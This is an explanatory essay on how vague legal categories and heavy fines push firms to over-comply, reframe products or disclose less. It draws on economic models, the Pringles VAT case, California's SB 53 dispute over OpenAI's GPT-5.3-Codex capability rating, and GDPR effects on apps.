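# How unclear regulatory categories change what AI developers build and disclose

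## The question and its terms

Many laws name a category, such as "personal data", "security", "drug" or "high-risk AI system", and attach taxes, duties or fines to whatever falls inside it. When it is unclear what the category covers and a wrong guess is expensive, a firm has reason to change what it makes, how it describes the product, or how much it discloses. Economists have modelled such behaviour since at least the 1980s. AI law raises the question of whether companies respond in the same way when their products may have dangerous abilities, which those companies are often best placed to measure.

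British value added tax (VAT) provides an everyday example. Most food in Britain carries no VAT, but potato crisps and "similar products made from the potato, or from potato flour" do. Procter & Gamble, then the maker of Pringles, argued that its snack fell outside those words. HMRC's *VFOOD8060*, a page from the tax authority's internal manual, describes the rulings. A tribunal ruled that regular Pringles, with over 40% potato flour, were taxable. The High Court disagreed in 2008, and the Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's decision in 2009. An earlier tribunal had ruled that the Pringles Dipper, a scoop-shaped version with 38% potato flour, was not taxed. The tax at stake on regular Pringles was as much as £100 million for past years and about £20 million for each future year, according to TaxationWeb's *Pringles lose at appeal court*. Walkers, another snack maker, lost a case over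 the same words in the First-tier Tribunal, *Walkers Snack Foods Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024).

The AI case is more recent. In February 2026 OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking ability under its own safety rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that the company had skipped safeguards that the rules require at that rating, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the company's wording "ambiguous" and explains that OpenAI meant the safeguards only for models that can also work alone over long periods. The disputed wording is in a company document, but a California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to follow the safety rules they publish.

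### Category lines, sharp and unclear

A *category line* is the boundary in a law between things that carry a set of duties and things that do not. A *sharp line* is a category line fixed by a number or a closed list, which a firm can check for itself. An *unclear line* is one that a careful firm cannot locate until a regulator or court decides where it falls.

In the Pringles case, the Court of Appeal held that judges could tell which side of the line a product was on without knowing exactly where the line ran. That works for a court, which decides about one product after the fact, but a firm planning its next recipe needs to know where the line is. TaxationWeb reported that a tax director at Ernst & Young complained that the judges had missed a chance to give "coherent guidance" on snacks.

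Most laws mix the two types of line. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the law behind the OpenAI dispute, covers developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its main duties apply to those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company can check both figures against its own records. The law also relies on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to certain disasters. These must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition is unclear despite its numbers, because the developer has to judge what is foreseeable and what counts as a material contribution.

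Developers can also misread a number. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who share models on the platform Hugging Face refer to the European Union's AI Act. One of them mistook an indicative computing figure in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines for a threshold in the Act, and concluded that the model was not a "general-purpose AI model". Even if correct, that conclusion would have removed only one set of duties, since others depend on how people use the model. Similar confusion can arise when two laws define the same term differently, as the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation do with "safety component". *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who had to classify AI systems, warns that someone who knows one definition may misread the other without noticing.

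### Three kinds of uncertainty

A firm may be unsure what the law means, what the facts are, or whether anyone will enforce the law.

Words such as "substantial", "significant" and "principal", which Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) list in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, make a law's meaning uncertain. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, treats uncertainty about how a law applies to known facts as a separate type. The two have much the same effect on a firm planning a product. Procter & Gamble knew its recipe to the percentage point and could read the statute, but it still could not tell which side of the legal line Pringles were on. An unclear line is one with this kind of uncertainty.

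Even a perfectly drafted rule can leave uncertainty about facts. A 60 mph speed limit is precise, but Baker and Raskolnikov point out that radar guns and speedometers can be wrong. AI developers face a severe form of this problem because they cannot measure a model's abilities directly. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking because it could not rule out the relevant abilities, although it was not certain the model had them. The model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests, but the tests lacked some features of real targets, such as active defences and monitoring. A clearer definition of "High" would have reduced this uncertainty only a little.

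Uncertainty about enforcement is uncertainty about whether someone will notice a breach, whether they will act on it, and how large the sanction will be. For example, not every speeding driver gets a ticket, and under US law the fine for insider trading can be anywhere from 100% to 300% of the gain. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In November 2026 the same office sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

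These kinds of uncertainty need separate treatment because they have different remedies. Better drafting does not help a regulator that lacks staff, and a developer that doesn't know what its model can do won't find out from more inspectors. The kinds also affect firms' profits differently in Baker and Raskolnikov's formal model.

### How firms may respond

*Over-compliance* means doing more than the law requires, or giving up lawful activity, to stay clear of a legal line. Baker and Raskolnikov give an example from the US Clean Water Act, under which the regulator can impose a permit and a waste management plan on a small livestock farm that it judges to be a "significant contributor of pollutants". The farm can capture more of its waste to avoid that judgment, but it does not know whether 25%, 50% or 90% would be enough. Suppose 50% is enough and the farm captures 90% to be safe. Even a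 clear rule would have required the first 50 points, so only the other 40 are over-compliance. An unclear line can also lead to *under-compliance*, which means doing less than the law requires, if the farm guesses low or gambles and captures only 30%.

Over-compliance is hard to study because the true answer, 50% in this example, becomes known only once the regulator rules, and many firms never get a ruling. Researchers have to infer the excess from a comparison, for example with similar firms under a clearer rule.

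*Reframing* means changing a product's description, stated purpose or design so that it falls in a lighter regulatory category, while its use or risk stays largely the same. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a possible case. A firm could place a person between an AI system and its customers, and so arguably take the system outside the EU's AI Act, although this human "veneer" might do nothing to reduce the harm the AI can cause. The paper does not show that firms have done this.

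A firm that evades a rule hides or falsifies something, whereas a firm that reframes can answer every question truthfully and rely on the wording of the law. Unlike honest redesign, reframing does not reduce the risk. The firm's motive is irrelevant to this distinction. The farm that captures more waste may care only about avoiding the permit, but it has not reframed anything, because the river is cleaner. In practice the judgment can be difficult, since a change may lower the risk slightly and the legal burden a great deal.

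*Reduced transparency* means testing, recording or publishing less because the information could place a product in a heavier category. Withholding information for a legitimate protective reason is different. SB 53 lets developers redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those that do must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI similarly published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, leaving out details that could help attackers.

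The useful question is whether the company would have withheld the same information if it had no bearing on the product's category. Outsiders can rarely answer this with confidence. They can at least see a declared redaction, but a test the company chose not to run leaves no results to find. A company may also have a sound security reason for withholding information and benefit legally from doing so.

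### When a penalty is heavy

A penalty is *heavy* when it is large relative to the profit the firm expects from the product. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, one such fine equals 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is light unless violations multiply or a lawsuit and bad publicity follow. Someone who shares a model for free makes no profit from it, so almost any fine is heavy.

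Firms can sometimes reduce the penalty for misjudging an unclear category. Procter & Gamble kept paying VAT on Pringles during its appeals, so it owed no back taxes when it lost. The law can also reduce the penalty through a *safe harbour*, a set of conditions that protect a firm from liability if it meets them. SB 53 contains a modest one, under which a developer that includes the required information about a model in a larger document, such as a system card, counts as having met that requirement.

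### What AI developers disclose

*Capability disclosure* is what a developer tells the public or a regulator about its AI model's abilities, especially dangerous ones. Much of it appears in a *system card*, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, includes results from simulated network attacks and from questions about laboratory work with viruses, along with findings by outside testers. A developer's *safety framework* is its published rules for testing models and choosing safeguards. The central parts of a framework are its *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or reports are required. OpenAI's framework, for example, rates a model "High" for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably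 well-defended targets. Laws can also set capability thresholds.

SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so each developer is legally bound by lines it draws itself. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues call this approach *Trust but Verify* (2026). Under it, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, but these are not yet law.

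### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that an unclear category line, combined with a heavy penalty, causes firms to over-comply, reframe or reduce transparency more than they would if the line were sharp and the duties and penalty were the same. There is plenty of evidence that firms react to a law, but proving this claim requires evidence that they react to the law's lack of clarity.

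Firms say that unclear law bothers them. In a survey of business leaders in 35 countries, described in Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*, three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on international tax rules. On AI, *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites a growing number of studies and surveys that link uncertainty about the rules to hesitant investment. Such answers are good evidence that firms dislike uncertainty, but they commit firms to nothing, and companies that want lighter regulation have an interest in giving them.

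Compliance cost is a rival explanation. A firm may drop a product because the duties are expensive, and would have dropped it even if the category were clear. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them, lists missing guidance and uncertain interpretation alongside the burden of "high-risk" requirements, product liability and copyright lawsuits. Several of these can contribute to one decision. If firms cluster just under a numerical threshold, cost is the more likely reason, because they know exactly where the line is.

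Commercial motives are another rival explanation. The Pringles Dipper ended up in a lighter tax category than the ordinary Pringle, but HMRC describes its scoop shape as designed for dipping, which is a commercial reason to make it. An AI developer may keep test results from competitors, or limit a model's release because computing power is short, and would do the same if no law existed.

The remaining rival explanation is weak enforcement. A firm that expects nobody to check can ignore a clear rule as easily as an unclear one. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of publishing no risk tiers for its new models, although the company had promised in a May framework to assign each model a tier from one to three in four categories of risk. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident of its compliance, and it maintains a second framework under which it did publish ratings,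 so how the two fit together is somewhat debatable. But the promise to assign tiers is fairly clear, and if the accusation is right, unclear wording is a poor explanation for the gap. If weak enforcement is the cause, such gaps should close after a regulator sues or fines somebody, even if the rules stay the same.

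## What theory predicts when the line is unclear and the fine is large

Economic models of regulation usually assume that a firm weighs what it gains from an activity against what it expects to pay for it, and obeys the law only as far as that is profitable. Older models also assumed that the firm knows exactly what the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, dropped that assumption and found that an unclear limit can lead a firm to either over-comply or under-comply.

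### The Calfee–Craswell model

Let x be the amount of some activity that profits a firm and harms other people. In Calfee and Craswell's example, a railway's trains throw sparks into neighbouring fields, and x is the risk of fire, which rises if the railway runs more trains or spends less on spark arresters. The firm gains B(x) and other people lose L(x). Each extra unit of x adds less to the gain and more to the loss than the one before. The best level for society is x\*, where one more unit adds as much to the firm's gain as to other people's loss. At that level B′(x\*) = L′(x\*), where a prime marks a rate of change.

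A firm that exceeds the legal limit pays for all the harm it causes, L(x), and a firm at or below the limit pays nothing. If the firm knows the limit is x\*, it goes exactly that far. Stopping earlier would sacrifice profit without reducing its liability, and beyond x\* it would bear the full cost of any further harm.

Now suppose the firm has to choose x before a court fixes the limit, and knows only how likely each possible limit is. Let F(x) be the chance that the limit turns out to be below x, which is also the chance that the firm will have to pay. Its expected profit is then

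P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and one more unit of x changes that profit by

P′(x) = B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x).

At x\* the firm's marginal gain equals the marginal harm, so L′(x\*) can replace B′(x\*):

P′(x\*) = [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*).

The firm does more harm than is best for society if [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*) is positive, and less if it is negative. The first term is the extra harm multiplied by the chance that the firm never has to pay for it, which gives the firm a reason to do more harm. In the second term, F′(x\*) is how fast the chance of liability rises with x, and L(x\*) is the full amount a liable firm pays. This term gives the firm a reason to do less harm, because cutting back a little improves its odds of paying nothing.

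Calfee and Craswell measure over-compliance against x\*, the level that is best for society, because nobody yet knows what the law will require. They show that over-compliance is quite likely even when a court is equally likely to set the limit too high or too low. This contradicts some earlier writers, who had suggested that court errors change behaviour only if they lean one way. Under-compliance is most likely where the best policy is to reduce the risk almost to zero, because liability payments are then small.

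### A worked example

Suppose B(x) = 20x − x²/2 and L(x) = x²/2. Then B′(x) = 20 − x equals L′(x) = x at x\* = 10, where the harm is 50. A court will set the limit within w of 10, with every value equally likely. At x = 10 the chance of liability is one half for any w, but it rises with x at the rate 1/(2w), so it rises faster when the range is narrower.

| Where the limit may lie | Damages | Push towards more harm | Push towards less harm | Firm's choice of x | Chance that the choice is lawful | Choice if the firm pays only for excess harm |
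|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | Harm caused | – | – | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 8 to 12 (w = 2) | Harm caused | 5 | 12.5 | 8.76 | 81% | 11.17 |
| 5 to 15 (w = 5) | Harm caused | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 11.86 |
| 2 to 18 (w = 8) | Harm caused | 5 | 3.13 | 10.67 | 46% | 12.21 |
| 2 to 18 (w = 8) | Twice the harm | 0 | 6.25 | 8.52 | 59% | 10 |

When the range is narrow (w = 2), each unit of restraint improves the firm's odds of avoiding the fine by 25 percentage points, and the firm over-complies. When w is 8, each unit improves the odds by only about six points, and the firm under-complies. Whether an unclear line leads to over-compliance therefore depends on how wide the range is.

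Whether the firm under- or over-complies also depends on the size of the penalty. Under an old rule in the economics of crime, the penalty should double if offenders pay only half the time. In the example with w = 8, following that rule turns mild under-compliance into marked over-compliance. Doubling cancels the advantage of sometimes escaping, because the firm pays twice the harm in half the cases, but it also doubles what the firm can save by reducing its chance of being penalized. Calfee and Craswell's formula gives a correct multiplier of about 1.23 here.

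### Why the jump at the line matters

The last column of the table shows what happens if a firm over the limit pays only for the excess, L(x) minus the harm it would have caused at the limit. With z for the limit and f(z) for the likelihood of each value, expected profit becomes

P(x) = B(x) − ∫₀ˣ [L(x) − L(z)] f(z) dz

and its rate of change is B′(x) − F(x)L′(x). At x\* this equals [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*), which can never be negative. The push towards over-compliance has gone, because a firm just over the limit now owes almost nothing and has little to gain from being just inside it. What remains is the chance of escaping payment, which leads only to under-compliance. Under this rule the old advice to double the penalty works exactly, as the bottom row of the table shows.

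In the model, firms therefore over-comply because the amount they owe jumps when they cross the line. According to Calfee and Craswell, when courts know exactly how much harm a lawful firm would have caused, they often charge only for the harm beyond that amount. When that harm is probabilistic, as with sparks and fires, they sometimes charge for all of it. Regulatory categories often create a large jump. For example, a snack that counts as a potato crisp bears VAT on its whole price, even if it barely qualifies.

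If every offender pays the same fixed fine K, the firm's marginal incentive at x\* becomes L′(x\*) − KF′(x\*). Cutting back then reduces the chance of paying the fine but not its size, so a larger K always strengthens the incentive for restraint.

### A category with no middle course

Under many regulatory categories, a product is either covered and subject to all the duties at once, or not covered. A firm therefore can't adjust in small steps, as a railway can by running slightly fewer trains.

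Suppose a product has a 0.3 chance of falling in a heavily regulated category, and complying with the category's rules costs the firm 5. If the firm doesn't comply and a regulator later decides that the category covers the product, it pays a fine. A fine of 10 would cost the firm 3 on average, so it ignores the rules, but a fine of 100 would cost it 30 on average, so it complies. Complying becomes the less expensive choice once the fine exceeds about 16.7.

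Suppose ten firms are in this position and the category actually covers three of them. A clear line would make those three comply and leave the other seven alone. With an unclear line and a fine of 100, all ten comply, and the seven that are not covered spend a total of 35 on duties they don't have. With an unclear line and a fine of 10, none complies, including the three that should. An unclear line therefore harms lawful activity when the penalty is heavy and leaves real risks unregulated when it is light.

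The firm may also be able to reframe the product. Suppose this costs 1 and cuts the chance of being covered to 0.02. Under the fine of 100, the firm's expected cost is then 1 plus 2, or 3, which is less than the cost of complying. Reframing is the cheapest choice at any fine between about 3.6 and 200. Below that range, it is cheaper to ignore the category, and above it, the remaining 2% risk makes complying cheaper. If reframing left the chance of coverage above 0.04, the firm facing a fine of 100 would comply instead.

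Now suppose the firm can't redescribe the product, which earns only 4. The firm would lose 1 by complying and an expected 26 by releasing the product without complying, so it withdraws the product. The law never covered seven in ten such products, and withdrawing those is the costliest form of over-compliance. Firms would have withdrawn the other three in ten even if the line were clear, because complying costs more than those products earn.

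The example gives less support to the idea that unclear lines encourage more reframing than sharp ones. If a category depends on a product's stated purpose, a firm also has reason to change the statement under a clear rule, and it can then be sure that the change has worked. A line is hard to reframe around when it depends on something difficult to change, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. A sharp line can still have an advantage, because a closed list or a number often removes the arguments about wording that make a small change of description worth trying.

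### Targeted enforcement and firms' profits

Calfee and Craswell assume that every firm found over the limit pays. Regulators with limited resources tend to pursue the worst offenders, a practice known as targeted enforcement. Baker and Raskolnikov model it with the livestock farm that must guess how much waste the law expects it to capture. If the regulator decides that the farm should have captured a share a and it captured a smaller share x, the probability of enforcement is the shortfall, a − x. The farm minimises the cost of its waste control, c(x), plus the expected sanction:

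c(x) + S ∫ₓ¹ (a − x) f(a) da

where S is the sanction and f(a) is the likelihood of each possible standard.

Suppose a farm captures 50% of its waste, and its chance of facing enforcement rises by one percentage point for each point it falls short of the standard. If the standard is certain to be 50%, the farm faces no sanction. If the standard is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, the farm falls short by 25 points half the time, so the chance of enforcement is 12.5%. If the two possibilities are 10% and 90%, the chance is 20%. The average standard is 50% in every case, but the farm is worse off when the strict possibility gets stricter and gains nothing when the lenient one gets more lenient. Baker and Raskolnikov prove that increasing the uncertainty in this way, without changing the average, always makes such a farm worse off. The same holds if enforcement is certain but fines rise with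 the size of the violation.

The proof covers profits, not how much waste the farm captures, which could rise or fall. Firms that say they would pay higher taxes for clearer law may therefore be sincere and still not change their conduct. Without targeting, greater uncertainty does not always reduce profits. In the worked example above, the firm expects to earn 150 when it knows the limit, 125 when the limit lies between 5 and 15, and 125.6 when the range widens to between 2 and 18.

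Unlike vague law, uncertainty about the inspection rate does not change a farm's conduct or expected costs, as long as the average rate stays the same. A farm that thinks rates of 10% and 30% are equally likely plans as if the rate were 20%. The same is true of uncertainty about the size of a fine. Measurement errors, however, hurt a targeted firm just as vague law does.

The result reverses when a firm must get approval before it acts and the regulator approves only proposals that clear the standard easily. An unclear standard then gives the firm some chance of a lenient reading. If the reading is strict, the regulator refuses the proposal, and how strict the reading was makes no difference to the firm. Baker and Raskolnikov give zoning variances and advance tax rulings as examples. Firms that depend on such approvals may have less reason to ask for clear law than firms that face inspection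 afterwards.

### Compliance as a probability

Calfee and Craswell's benchmark, x\*, is often unknown. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, gives the example of US companies that move their legal home abroad, often to reduce their American tax. In 2004 Congress imposed a harsh tax regime on companies that do this, unless they have "substantial business activities" in the new country. Economic theory does not determine how much foreign activity is best. The tax authorities took ten years and three attempts to interpret the phrase. They began with a list of factors, a safe harbour and worked examples, then tried a list of factors with no explanation, and finally adopted a sharp line requiring 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country.

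Raskolnikov proposes measuring compliance by the probability that the authorities would accept a firm's position as lawful. Under this measure, the ambiguity in the older results mostly disappears. In simulations, including a rerun of Calfee and Craswell's own, greater certainty generally goes with greater compliance. Raskolnikov notes that simulations are not a proof, though the pattern holds under several assumptions about the odds.

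In the worked example, too, the firm's choice is certain to be lawful under a sharp limit, 81% likely to be lawful when w is 2, and 46% likely when w is 8. This is consistent with over-compliance, because an unclear line can make firms too cautious and still leave some of them in breach. When w is 2, the firm causes less harm than is best for society, yet it has a 19% chance of breaking the law because guarding against every possible ruling would cost too much.

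Raskolnikov also expects compliance with a vague standard to decline over time if the government stays silent. Lawyers gradually converge on a shared reading, which makes the standard feel more certain than it is, and clients press them to accept readings that cost less to follow. The regulator can stop this decline by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains unclear. If this account is right, over-compliance should be strongest while a law is new and fade as legal advice accumulates. A study of only the first year or two would then overstate the lasting effect.

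### Unknown odds, cautious managers and a laboratory test

All these models assume that the firm knows its chance of being covered, but a real firm may have no idea whether that chance is 0.1 or 0.6. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, argues that this aversion explains how criminal law can deter people who have never read it, because people who are unsure where the line is "play it safe" and keep well away from it.

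In the category example, a firm that planned for a 0.6 chance of a fine of 10 would expect to lose 6 and would pay 5 to comply, while a firm sure that the chance was 0.3 would expect to lose 3 and would not comply. Ambiguity can also discourage reframing. If a redescribed product might still have a 0.1 chance of being covered, a cautious firm facing a fine of 100 would put the cost of reframing at 11, which is 1 for the reframing itself plus an expected fine of 10, and would pay the 5 to comply instead.

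Stevenson's argument concerns individuals and crimes, and it does not carry over easily to firms. Stevenson is not much worried about excessive caution because most conduct close to a crime has little value. But a product just outside a regulated category may be very useful. Economists usually assume that companies are indifferent to risk, since shareholders can spread their investments. Baker and Raskolnikov accept exceptions, such as firms whose managers impose their own caution and firms that fear bankruptcy. Calfee and Craswell show that dislike of risk strengthens the incentive to over-comply. A fine that could ruin a small developer should therefore change its conduct more than a fine set at the same multiple of expected profit would change a large developer's.

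Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the basic prediction in a laboratory. Participants chose a level of activity while the experimenters varied how far the permitted limit could move. When the limit varied only a little, participants over-complied, choosing less activity than was best. As the variability grew, they shifted to choosing more than was best, and compliant choices gradually became rarer. The firm in the worked example shifts in the same order, from 8.76 to 10 to 10.67. Even the smallest variability made individual behaviour erratic, so the limit no longer coordinated what people did.

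The experiment is good evidence that people respond to uncertain limits roughly as the theory predicts, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to vague wording. As Baker and Raskolnikov describe it, participants moved a slider and saw the payoffs for each position in numbers and on a graph. They did not have to interpret a phrase such as "significant contributor", and they could not escape the limit by describing the activity differently. The uncertainty in the experiment could equally represent uncertainty about measurement or enforcement.

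### The case for vague law

Lawyers call a sharp line a rule and an unclear one a standard. A speed limit of 50 mph is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the main difference is timing, since legislators give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards. According to Lang's (2016) summary in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, Kaplow concluded that rules cost more to write but less to follow and enforce, and that a standard need not be any less certain than a rule. Muchmore adds that piling on detail eventually makes the law less certain, so legislators who add definitions and exceptions to clarify a line can end up making it less clear.

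Shiffrin defends vagueness in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, arguing that standards such as "reasonable" or "good faith" make people think about how they ought to treat each other, whereas rules let them comply by rote. She gives the example of several European towns and villages that removed signs, markings and other traffic controls. Speeds and the severity of accidents fell, apparently because drivers paid more attention. She does not claim that standards always work better, and she expects that suddenly removing rules people rely on could go badly.

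Shiffrin's argument assumes that people know the standard and try to follow it. The firm in the economic models is closer to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wants to know only what the courts will do to him. Under a standard like "reasonable care", such a firm asks its lawyers how likely it is to be held liable. Shiffrin also considers deliberation under threat one of the more troubling kinds, so a heavy fine weakens her case.

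Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, disputes the belief that rules are more predictable than vaguer standards. A rule may be clear to lawyers and still surprise the people it governs. In one California case, a contractor who had promised to pay for injury to property damaged a steam turbine while replacing its cover. The traditional rule enforces clear wording as written, so the contractor would have had to pay. The state's Supreme Court instead allowed the contractor to offer evidence that both sides had meant only other people's property. Raban argues that this vaguer approach better protected what the parties expected, though a federal appeals court has complained that it creates uncertainty "where certainty is essential". The argument seems strongest for people who rely on shared, informal understandings without legal advice, and weaker for a company whose lawyers have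 read the rule or for new technologies about which few such understandings exist.

Economists have also defended legal uncertainty because it can separate valuable conduct from less valuable conduct. EU competition law exempts certain agreements between suppliers and distributors from a general ban if the firms' market shares are below 30%, but firms cannot be sure how the European Commission will measure their share. Lang observes that a firm at 25% runs some risk of a fine and will go ahead only if the agreement is worth enough, while a firm at 35% has some chance of escaping a fine and will go ahead if the agreement is very valuable. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, make a related argument about care in avoiding accidents. With a known standard, people who find care easy and people who find it hard all take exactly the care required. With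 an uncertain one, those who find it easier take more care. They also tend to guess that the law expects roughly what would be sensible for someone like themselves, which brings their conduct closer to what an ideal, individually tailored law would require.

The size of the penalty matters to both arguments. Suppose the firm at 25% has a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken finding against it. With a fine of 100, it gives up any agreement worth less than 10, and with a fine of 1,000, any worth less than 100. The sorting continues as the fine rises, but firms give up more lawful agreements. Lang takes the fine as given and assumes the authority has placed the threshold as well as it can. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model, a careless firm pays only for the harm it causes. In both models, firms change only what they do. A firm that can easily change how it describes its conduct instead escapes the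 sorting, whatever the value of that conduct.

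## Over-compliance under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) attaches very large fines to some loosely worded categories, so it ought to produce the over-compliance that the models predict. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It governs what organisations may do with information about people, and it binds firms outside the EU that target people inside it. Economists have studied it closely because it took effect on a known date and affected things that outsiders can count, such as apps in a store or trackers on a web page.

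Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €20 million, however little of its business is European. A US publisher that earns €50 million a year, 1% of it from European readers, could be fined up to 40 times its annual European revenue. For a publisher that earns the same €50 million entirely in Europe, the maximum is less than five months' revenue.

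### Where the law is unclear

Under the GDPR, "personal data" means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so anonymous data falls outside the law. Pseudonymised data, in which someone has replaced names with codes and kept the key elsewhere, is harder to classify. Whether people remain identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, and those means grow as more databases become available. The definition also covers online identifiers such as IP addresses and cookie numbers, which websites handle on almost every visit.

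A firm also needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, of which consent is the best known. Another, "legitimate interest", lets a firm process data without consent when this is necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate purposes, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. The firm makes this judgment itself, and a regulator may later disagree. There is less uncertainty about tracking and advertising on websites, where EU regulators have long held that consent is the proper ground. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) describes legitimate interest as a risky strategy that regulators discourage.

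A firm that loses or leaks personal data must tell its regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk is "high", it must also tell the people affected. The GDPR defines neither threshold by a number of records. The maximum fine for failing to report is €10 million or 2% of turnover, which is lower than for the most serious violations.

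### The personal-data line in court and in Brussels

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in June 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would do this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own bodies, found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. The EU's General Court, a lower court, annulled that decision in 2023.

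In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the General Court's annulment. It agreed with the General Court that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person, since the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But it held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB, not Deloitte, could identify them when it collected the comments. The case concerned the rules for EU bodies, but these define personal data as the GDPR does, so Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* advises private firms to follow the ruling too.

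The same file can therefore be personal data for the sender and not for the recipient. A recipient that had treated coded data as personal to be safe may now be able to stop, but only if it is confident that it could not identify anyone from the data. Buying another dataset could change that. The ruling narrowed what counts as personal data for recipients but left the boundary unclear. It came more than eight years after the bank failed, and the Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court for another decision.

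In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data so that data would not count as personal for every organisation merely because one of them could identify the people concerned. The law firm Jones Day expected the change, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to "narrow and clarify" the term (*EU Digital Omnibus*, 2025). National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, resisted, and a draft from February 2026 deleted the new paragraph (IAPP, *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations between the EU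 institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done by late October. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the privacy parts of the package.

A new definition of personal data might not help firms much if regulators read it cautiously. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written by critics of the GDPR's enforcement, argues that authorities that turned the law into a "law of everything" would also read new exemptions narrowly. The opposite worry is that a clearer definition would protect people less. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the Commission's change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

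The Council's text on legitimate interest would make the rule both clearer and more lenient. It would presume that a company has an overriding legitimate interest when it processes personal data "in the context of AI", according to noyb's *AI* (2026), though people would keep a right to object in specific cases. noyb opposes the change, and its founder, Max Schrems, warns that it would cover any project with some AI component. If so, firms would have a reason to add AI to projects that don't need it so that the presumption applies.

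### Apps that left the Google Play Store

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, checked each quarter from mid-2016 to autumn 2019 whether 4.1 million apps were still available on the Google Play Store. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a normal quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. Launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage. The fall in launches mattered more, because each generation of apps launched after the law took effect was used 45.3% less, relative to the number of Android users, than those launched before it.

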